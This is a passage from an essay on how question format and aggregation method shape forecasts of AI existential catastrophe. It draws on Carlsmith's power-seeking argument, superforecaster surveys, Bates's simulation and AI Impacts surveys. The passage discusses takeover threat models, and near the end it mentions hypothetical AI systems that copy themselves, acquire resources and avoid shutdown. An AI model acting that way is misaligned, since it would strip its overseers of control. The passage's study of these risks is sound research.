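| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
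| *The six figures multiplied* | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Overall figure given* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. So they thought people would quite likely face a strong temptation to use misaligned systems, but expected the damage to stay limited.

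Carlsmith says he has moved only a little toward the forecasters' estimates. Their written arguments didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. He compared himself to experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. He also considers the final premise largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their final product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

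The last two rows of the table show gaps in opposite directions between direct and stage-by-stage estimates, so the multiple-stage fallacy, a habit of underrating each stage, can't explain both. In May 2023 the group put the overall risk at 1%, five times what its medians for the stages imply. The forecasters who worked alone gave an overall median of 0.3%, a third of what their medians for the stages imply.

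### Why multiplying medians is misleading

Medians don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do. Here are three imaginary forecasters who each combine two stages perfectly.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2, given stage 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Second forecaster | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 36% |

The median of the three forecasters' products is 36%, but their median answers multiply to 16%. Anyone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that splitting the question had more than halved the estimate, although all three forecasters were consistent. If the answers were 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the error would go the other way, because the medians would multiply to 25% while the median product would be 9%.

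The same thing happened with the real forecasters. Twenty of the 21 who worked alone answered on all six premises. Multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median gives 0.14%, about a sixth of the 0.9% from multiplying the medians. Eighteen of the 21 also gave a single number for the overall risk. The median of those numbers is 0.3%, but the mean is 2.6% because a few people gave figures between 5% and 15%. These differences come only from how the group's answers are summarised, and any effect of framing would have to be detectable against them.

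The cleaner comparison is between each forecaster's overall figure and the product of their own answers for each stage. The two match for 13 of the 21 forecasters, allowing for rounding. Four others don't allow a clear comparison because they left a gap, gave only an upper limit, or gave two answers. For the remaining four, the two figures clearly differ. One gave 5% overall where the product was 2.8%, and another gave 12% where the product was 16%.

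The other two differences are much larger. One forecaster gave 5% overall with a product of 0.007%, and another gave 15% with a product of 0.4%. Each overall figure is identical to that person's answer on permanent loss of control, so they may have misread the overall question or repeated the earlier answer, and these differences may not be examples of the fallacy. In any case, the 5% can't be a consistent estimate for all six premises, because that forecaster's answers imply only a 2.4% chance of getting as far as a trillion dollars of damage.

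Good Judgment did ask about the fallacy. Near the end of the survey, it asked the forecasters whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. The question was sensible, but its wording and placement weaken it as a test. It began by explaining that a list of premises might bias people towards low numbers, which suggests the answer. It also came after the stages, and someone who had just worked out a product of 0.3% would struggle to say what they would have thought without it. Asking half the group for a direct estimate first would have avoided both problems.

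### A 6% risk by 2200

In a supplementary question, the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would, by 2200, drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future potential. This question had no list of premises, so one might read the 6% as their direct estimate and the 1% as a figure lowered by estimating in stages.

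The 6% and 1% estimates answer questions that differ too much for a direct comparison. The 6% assumes AGI, which the group gave only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. The 1% includes the possibility that the relevant systems never arrive. Assuming that they do arrive raises it only to 1.25% (1% divided by the 80% chance of arrival), so most of the gap remains.

The later deadline could account for the rest. If APS systems arrive in 2050 and carry a steady yearly risk that adds up to 1.25% by 2070, that risk would add up to 9% by 2200, more than the 6% the group gave. The yearly risk might well change, since people could learn to control such systems or the systems could become more dangerous. Still, the 130 years between the deadlines leave little of the gap to attribute to framing.

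The two questions also concern different kinds of AI. The group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI. Carlsmith notes that these answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. If AGI is the more demanding standard, a world with AGI by 2070 may also be more dangerous. The AGI question also doesn't require strong incentives, or misaligned systems that were tempting to deploy, so it includes some routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

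### The argument of "Dissolving AI Risk"

Critics of stage-by-stage estimates usually say they come out too low. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Alex Bates argued that the usual way of reading them makes the risk look too high, because people pay too little attention to how uncertain they are about each stage.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's model by assuming that AGI is invented, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a stage to exclude cases where someone deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. Respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, while their average estimates for the stages multiply to 18.7%. For the self-described experts the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

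This is the closest these data come to a direct comparison, and the difference is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. It's fairly small, though, and Bates took it as a sign that people's answers were consistent. The comparison also has the same problem as the medians, because Bates multiplied the average answers. Suppose half of a group gives 90% to each of two stages and the other half gives 10%. The average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the individual products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If some respondents were pessimistic about most stages and others optimistic about most, the direct answers could average more than 18.7% without anyone being inconsistent.

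The main argument concerns the spread of the answers. Bates created 5,000 imaginary forecasters, each by picking a respondent's answer at random separately for each stage, then multiplying the answers. About half of the resulting estimates of total risk were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

The totals cluster at the low end because a high draw cannot offset a low one. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a further stage at 100%, the maximum, leaves the total at 1.3%. Bates thinks people miss this because they expect high and low draws to cancel out, as good and bad days at a factory would. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but that in a smaller number of possible worlds it is very high.

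Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no sign of aliens. The essay explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising because there is a 50% chance of that outcome.

The comparison holds only in part. An average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. In the AI model, each total is already the probability of a single event, so the ordinary average is the right summary. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29% should bet as though it were 15%. The geometric mean, 5.4%, is not that person's overall probability of the event. When the stage probabilities are drawn independently, the average of their products equals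 the product of their averages, so drawing them at random is no reason to lower the 18.7%.

Bates partly allows for this, writing that one could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds and that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. That seems right, since a 15% risk made up of many safe worlds and a few terrible ones calls for research into which kind we are in, and Bates recommends spending more on that question. But the distribution affects how we should respond to a 15% risk without lowering that risk to 1.6%.

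The conclusion that half of the possible worlds are that safe depends on the draws being independent. Suppose, for example, that 10% of respondents are optimists who give each of five stages a probability of 5%, and that everyone else gives each stage 80%.

| | Real respondents | Imaginary forecasters from independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a total risk of about 2% or less | 10% | 41% |
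| Average risk | 29% | 20% |

Each imaginary forecaster has five chances to receive an optimist's answer, and one such answer is enough to lower the total to about 2%. A small minority of optimists therefore produces a low total in two-fifths of cases. The average also falls, because mixing separates the answers of the many respondents who were pessimistic at every stage. Very low answers affect the geometric mean even more. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% before running the model, and a single 0% left in the data could have reduced the geometric mean to zero.

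Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the easiest way to build AGI turned out to be simulating a human brain, that might also make alignment easy, so answers about building AGI and aligning it should be correlated. After some early experiments, Bates judged that the problem wasn't fatal but that fixing it would take a better statistician. Bates also tested whether the method produces low-risk worlds even when the answers barely differ, by feeding in copies of Carlsmith's probabilities that differed by no more than 1%. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's original total, so the low-risk worlds come from real disagreement in the answers. This test can't show whether it was legitimate to mix one person's answers with another's.

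The model also assumes that catastrophe requires every stage. Bates searched forum archives for alternatives and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that had reused it. To check whether the number of stages mattered, Bates merged some that seemed hard to separate, leaving four. Very low totals became somewhat rarer, but the geometric mean barely changed. This doesn't test the assumption, because the four-stage version still requires every stage. Bates accepted that the model assumes humanity has to contain AGI only once, and that if containing one system doesn't mean containing the next, the model "greatly misspecifies" the problem.

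## How question format changes survey answers about AI catastrophe

Good Judgment's forecasters and Bates's respondents each answered only one set of questions, so their answers can't show what a different format would have produced. Other researchers have deliberately varied the format. None compared a chain of steps with a list of routes, but their surveys show how much answers can change even when the event is the same or nearly the same.

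### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

The largest shift in answers came from a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made private forecasts, then argued in online teams, with cash prizes for useful explanations. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

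According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The relative gap between the two groups was larger for extinction. The institute also asked 912 college graduates about extinction, and their answers fell between those of the two groups. It then asked the same graduates again, this time showing them a list of events of known probability, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and having them fill in the X in "1 in X".

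| Median answer | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as odds, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, whereas the tournament's AI experts halved theirs, from 6% to 3%, over four months of argument.

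Either change could have caused the drop. One commenter on the announcement suggested that odds may remind people of lotteries, while percentages remind them of elections. The examples may also have given people low numbers to copy. Or people may have taken being asked again, with hints, as a sign that their first answer had been too high.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a partial test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The examples clearly affected those people's answers, but this doesn't show how much the odds format contributed. Commenters proposed testing that by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group only common events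 as odds.

The lower figures aren't necessarily better. They imply that human extinction this century is less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. Anyone who believes this has to be almost certain of their own reasoning, and Ord and colleagues distrusted reports of one-in-a-billion risks for the same reason. Karger thought that people who chose the lowest number might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk was very low.

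An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 260,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the format on either group.

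People asked directly for a percentage rarely give an answer as small as 0.00001%, but they can reach one by multiplying ordinary percentages. Five stages at 4% each, for example, come to about 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. If someone estimates a risk at 2% directly but gets 1 in 10 million from their own stages, Yudkowsky's critique would imply that the stage estimates are wrong. The public survey suggests that the direct estimate could be wrong instead, which is also what MacGregor and Armstrong would expect if the true probability were tiny.

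Finding out which question format gives more accurate answers requires events with known probabilities. Karger gave the example of asking people in different ways how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge, and seeing which wording brings their answers closest to the truth. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment. After a few hundred participants, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether that would last, and the institute doesn't seem to have published the results.

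### A narrower cause with a higher number

The research group AI Impacts tested how question wording affects AI researchers' answers in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in six leading AI venues, offered them $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

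| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Terrorists, for instance, might use a system that does exactly what they tell it. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the group asked about loss of control typically gave the higher number. No single respondent broke the rules of probability, because each saw only one version of the question. But respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups' typical answers should have followed those rules too.

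The 3.2-point gap between the means is probably not due to chance, which would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, given the spread of answers in the survey's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2022 wave also produced medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. The most likely explanation is the one Tversky and Kahneman gave for the Istanbul forecasts, that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

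The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it was. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the first question and 51% did on the second. Because people favour round numbers, this shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The wording still affected what the public heard about the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines in January 2024 were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines could have given the figure as 10% if AI Impacts had asked only about losing control.

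In a question with a different layout, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Both figures are below the 16.2% in the table, although one would expect them to be higher, because the category could include other disasters and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist.

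The tendency to split probability evenly among options could explain part of this, since the worst outcome was one of five options here, while a question about a single event has two implicit ones. The number of options can't explain all of it, because the same layout produced a mean of 14% in 2022, close to that year's 15.7% for the first question in the table.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the worry that the researchers' 5% could shrink as the public's 5% did, to 1 in 15 million. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, so it's hard to see why they would write 5. Many researchers gave much higher numbers, and it's unlikely that all of them were trying to write tiny ones. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher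 figures than those who hadn't.

The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public's first median was also 5%, which rounding can't explain either. Some people may use a small percentage to mean "unlikely". Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Grace's last point is better evidence. If seeing a few examples of rare events were enough to reduce a considered estimate to almost zero, people who had spent years on the subject should have lower estimates than newcomers, but they don't.

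### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts found a much larger effect when it asked about timing. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date given for jobs should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it was not peculiar to one sample.

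Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed, and they are cautious about calling it a framing effect because the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That sequence may have mattered a good deal. Both questions are conjunctive, since every task or every job has to be automated, but only the question about occupations made people think of one of the hardest jobs to automate before they answered.

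A purer test of format used the same event throughout. Half the researchers gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of machines that could do every task, and the other half gave the probability for fixed numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate, so it averages them. (Some changes made no difference at all. Adding an example about biased AI systems to a definition of safety research left people's views on its priority where they were.)

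These effects can carry over into a chain of probabilities. Carlsmith's first premise is that people can build a certain kind of advanced AI by 2070. A forecaster who used this survey to estimate a similar premise would put it above 50% based on the answers about tasks, but below 50% based on the answers about occupations. Multiplying by the probabilities of the later stages would carry any error into the final estimate. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

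### What a condition and an audience can do

Some survey numbers differ because the questions describe different events. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The superforecasters were the more pessimistic group on this question, so their low estimates for extinction don't come from a general refusal to expect harm from AI.

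Changing the event a question asks about can also greatly narrow a disagreement. In a separate project, Karger and others brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included disasters that killed half of humanity and left people much worse off, the figures were 40% and 30%. Karger concluded that much of the dispute was about timing. The wider range of disasters may also account for some of the convergence, since it was introduced along with the longer period.

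Conditions in survey questions are easier to overlook. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that these respondents' median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

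The AI Impacts question with the 5% median was reused with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". In a conjunctive argument, this kind of assumption removes a stage. Adelstein's 2.6% estimate, for example, includes a 40% chance that people fail to shut dangerous systems down after a near miss. Assuming that nobody intervenes raises that stage to 100% and his total to 6.5%, even though his beliefs haven't changed.

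That is a large effect, but not nearly enough to turn 5% into 50%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and most of the gap existed before Soares spoke. Two and a half years of AI progress also separated the two surveys. Nobody asked the audience the question without the condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

The answer format may also have contributed. AI Impacts let people type any number, while the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Random answers would average 50%, counting each range as its midpoint, and would have a 57% chance of being 40% or higher. The audience's answers before the talk averaged 50.5%, and 57% were 40% or higher. The audience wasn't guessing at random, since 61% gave the same answer after the talk. But only 17% had described themselves as very or completely confident,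 and unsure people may well choose answers near the middle of a scale.

The ranges also exaggerate the effect of the talk. The median moved by 20 points because it crossed from one range to the next, while the mean rose by about 6 points, to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

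Self-selection affects the other surveys too, though less obviously. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI Impacts tried to avoid the problem by not mentioning risk in its invitation. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts alone can't explain that figure.

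### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to conjunctive and disjunctive versions of the question about AI catastrophe. The three AI Impacts wordings come closest, but they differ in how broadly they describe the cause and whether they set a deadline, and none splits the outcome into steps or routes. Claims about how much the conjunctive form lowers estimates of AI risk are therefore based on experiments about other subjects and evidence from a few people who already knew the theory.

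Adding the experiment to an existing survey would cost little. One group would estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, while other groups would first read either a list of steps or a list of routes to catastrophe and then give a single number. With about 650 people per version and answers as varied as those in 2023, AI Impacts would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the mean from 16% to 12%.

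Further groups would have to estimate a probability for each item, which the researchers would then combine. If the same people both read the steps as a story and rated them one by one, the two effects could cancel out and hide any difference. Each list would also need an entry for steps or routes that nobody had thought of. Without one, a difference between the groups might mean only that they had estimated different events.

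## Whether low numbers are favoured because scepticism looks like a virtue

Soares thought the positive versions of Carlsmith's argument did nothing about the multiple-stage fallacy, but they had a different purpose. Carlsmith explained in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people may think it "more virtuous" to be sceptical, and so give low probabilities to claims regardless of their content. If he is right, an estimate can come out too low even without a long list of stages, because stating the catastrophe as a claim and asking how likely it is can be enough.

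### What a habit of doubting claims would do

A person with this habit gives too low a probability to whatever they are asked about, so they underestimate the risk when asked whether humanity is doomed and overestimate it when asked whether humanity will be fine.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six premises, and Ben and Mia both believe each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The risk is then 26%. Ben wants to look sceptical, so he takes a fifth off every probability before he states it. Mia doesn't want to look sceptical, but she prefers middling numbers, so she moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 50%.

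| What they are asked to rate | Their real belief | Risk implied by Ben's answers | Risk implied by Mia's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There will be a catastrophe" | 26% | 21% | 31% |
| "Humanity will avoid a catastrophe" | 74% | 41% | 31% |
| Six premises that lead to catastrophe | 80% each | 7% | 16% |
| Six ways to avoid it, each assuming the earlier ones failed | 20% each | 35% | 16% |

Ben's answers imply a risk of between 7% and 41%, although his beliefs never change. His estimate is least accurate with the six premises, because he takes off a fifth six times. Mia's answers depend on how many parts the question has, but she gives the same risk whether the question is about catastrophe or survival. So Soares was right that rewording the argument doesn't help someone like Mia, and Carlsmith was right that it could help someone like Ben.

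The two habits also have opposite effects on an improbable claim. If both believe a premise has a 10% chance, Ben says 8% and Mia says 18%.

One way to tell them apart is to ask about a claim and its opposite. Mia's two answers add up to 100%, while Ben's add up to 80%. Carlsmith's lists can't be used for this test, because each of his positive figures is 100% minus the matching negative one. Anyone asked both questions in a row would probably do the same subtraction, so a researcher would have to ask each question to a separate group.

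### Where the pull towards low numbers might come from

Warnings against overconfidence are one possible source of the preference for low numbers. Soares described people who pick their numbers to be "virtuously uncertain". Taken literally, such warnings should produce more people like Mia, since they apply to numbers close to 0% as well as numbers close to 100%. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance is 99.9% sure that it won't happen, which is as bold as being 99.9% sure that it will. But 0.1% looks modest, and a person who takes "don't be overconfident" to mean "don't commit yourself to the alarming claim" will end up with a much lower number than the advice supports.

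People may also feel that whoever asserts a risk has to prove it. This rule makes sense for verdicts. A juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, because a criminal conviction requires more certainty than that, but the juror's estimate is still 70%. Someone who writes down 1% because the case for AI catastrophe remains unproven has confused the verdict with the belief. The rule also doesn't settle which side bears the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues chose survival stories partly to place it on the sceptic, and a reader who accepts that will arrive at a high number just as easily.

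The demand for proof is partly reasonable, though. If capable people have tried for years to make the case for a risk and it still has large gaps, the gaps are evidence against the risk. How much they should lower the estimate depends on how good a case one would expect to see if the risk were real.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander (2023) discusses whether concern for reputation biased the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, since nobody can collect a prize or be congratulated after humanity has died out. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If people are still here in 2100, a forecast of 20% for extinction will receive a penalty of 0.04, and a forecast of 0.12% will receive almost none. Since nobody would be left to calculate the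 scores after an extinction, forecasters who cared only about their scores would answer 0%, whatever they believed.

Alexander doubts that this explains the tournament's low numbers. Most of the prize money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction, and guesses about what other participants would say. He also points out that survival to 2100 would barely favour the superforecasters' 0.4% over the experts' 3%. The factor would be only 1.03, so participants had little to gain from understating the risk.

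Outside a tournament, people may not want to sound alarmist. This differs from the effect Carlsmith described, because someone who is afraid of sounding alarmist will give a low number to "we are doomed" and a high number to "we will be fine". Carlsmith's positive versions of the claim would therefore neither reveal this bias nor protect against it.

Authors can avoid sounding alarmist, without writing anything false, by publishing only a lower bound. Carlsmith's revised "over 10%" and the "at least 5%" of Cappelen and colleagues are both lower bounds. Lower bounds are easier to defend, and they may be all an author needs. If a 5% risk is enough to justify spending money on the problem, arguing for 50% gives readers something else to dispute.

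Readers want a best guess and tend to use whatever number they are given. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". The same day, Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reported this as simply 10%. Although the figures match, Hubinger's estimate also differs greatly from Carlsmith's "over 10%", which covered almost half a century and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

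The effect on a whole field could be large. Suppose that three authors have best guesses of 10%, 30% and 50%, and publish them as "at least 5%", "at least 10%" and "at least 20%". A reader who averages the published numbers gets about 12%, while the average of the best guesses is 30%. Giving a best guess with a range, as Carlsmith did in his original report, avoids this.

### Good reasons for a low number

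Most specific and dramatic forecasts turn out to be wrong, and a reader who knows this can reasonably give a low probability to one that seems convincing, even without finding a flaw in it. Suppose that one in a thousand forecasts of the end of civilization is correct, and that someone can make a persuasive case for every correct forecast and for 5% of the incorrect ones. Out of a thousand forecasts, one correct and about fifty incorrect ones will be persuasive, so the chance that a persuasive forecast is correct is about 2%.

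Many of the tournament's superforecasters seem to have thought about AI in this way. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Others remembered that technologies such as the internet had added less to economic growth than predicted. McCluskey could see why someone who followed AI through headlines would find 75 years of exaggeration, but he thought that by 2022 the industry had switched to underselling its progress.

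The presumption that claims about AI are hype did badly on at least one question. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of training an AI system by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. This is evidence that they underestimated AI progress. It is much weaker evidence that they underestimated the risk of extinction, because most of them already expected human-level AI by 2100 and still thought that people would survive it.

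Sceptics can also draw on the experiments on conjunctions. Forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break when the question supplied a cause for it, and accounts of AI catastrophe supply many causes. A reader who has just finished a gripping account has good reason to lower their first estimate.

Even a justified discount should be applied only once. If Ben has good reason to take a fifth off his estimate, because stories like this one are usually wrong, his estimate falls from 26% to 21%. If he instead takes a fifth off each of the six premises, he counts the same reason six times and his estimate falls to 7%. Anyone who estimates stage by stage therefore has to decide whether a doubt concerns one premise or the whole story.

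People who write about AI risk are also more worried than average, because worry brought many of them to the subject. Carlsmith acknowledged this about the people he talked to. The distortion can be large even if everyone is honest. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who have looked into the question, sixty put the risk at 1%, thirty at 10% and ten at 50%, for an average of 8.6%. If 5% of the least worried, 30% of the middle group and 90% of the most worried take jobs in the field, its 21 members will average 26% and the 79 people outside it will average 4%.

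In this example, selection has also removed the worried people from the outside group, since a general forecaster who became convinced that AI was likely to kill everyone might well stop being a general forecaster. Neither group's average therefore represents everyone who has studied the question. This does not show that the original 8.6% was correct.

Accusing someone of bias is a weak argument against their estimate. A person may say 0.1% because it sounds sensible, and the risk may still be 0.1%. It is also too easy to find a motive for any estimate. Safety researchers need the risk to be real to keep their jobs. Executives might exaggerate the risk to make their product sound powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. These explanations become evidence of bias only if someone can show that people's estimates change when their motives do.

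### The reasons sceptics gave

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, contains the fullest record of sceptics' reasons. It reports on a Forecasting Research Institute project that involved 22 people and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

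The sceptics' number is low partly because of how catastrophe was defined. The definition required that humanity die out, or that for at least a million years its population stay below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI systems wouldn't count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's premise about losing power. A very small probability for such an extreme event doesn't need a psychological explanation.

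Most of the sceptics' reasons were about AI and society. They expected new technology to spread slowly, and some thought that an AI would need much better robots before it could kill everyone. They saw no strong reason why a system's goals should require human extinction, when so many other goals are possible. They also thought that deceiving or attacking people would have downsides for the system itself, and that people would react to early signs of danger. The worried group disagreed with all of this, but these are claims about the world that evidence can support or undermine.

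Other reasons were closer to a general attitude. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the worried group was about the long chain of events needed for extinction. A participant called Blake in the report said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Another, called Gus, had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Some worried participants also thought this was a serious argument. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best sceptical arguments, one worried participant wrote that long arguments with vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong.

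If the sceptics had the habit Carlsmith described, they should have given low probabilities to other claims as well, but they often didn't. Their median chance of AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. They also gave a 30% chance to a wider set of terrible outcomes occurring within a thousand years. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the first three of Carlsmith's premises higher probabilities than he did.

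A narrower version of the hypothesis, that people mark down only claims that sound dramatic, fits better. The sceptics put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in any year by 2070 at 2%, while the worried group put it at 43%. Such growth would be dramatic but not necessarily bad, so fear of sounding like a doomsayer can't be the whole explanation. But the sceptics also believed that the world usually changes slowly, and someone who sincerely believes that should give low probabilities to both explosive growth and rapid extinction. Their answers don't show whether the sceptical attitude or the belief came first.

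Both groups accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent, when the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals. Admiring scepticism therefore leads to a low estimate of risk only if one also regards survival as the normal outcome.

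Many of the sceptics took the problem seriously and found their own numbers worrying. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They also said what would change their minds. If an evaluator found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A critic could reply that 1% is still remarkably low after such a discovery. The median sceptic put the chance of that discovery at only 1%.

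The project found signs that people listen mainly to their own side. The most informative event for the sceptics would have been superforecasters becoming worried. Prominent alignment researchers halving their estimates would have been among the most informative events for the worried group, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from it. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. They mention social incentives, training and personality as possible causes of the deeper differences between the groups, but say they don't know the answer.

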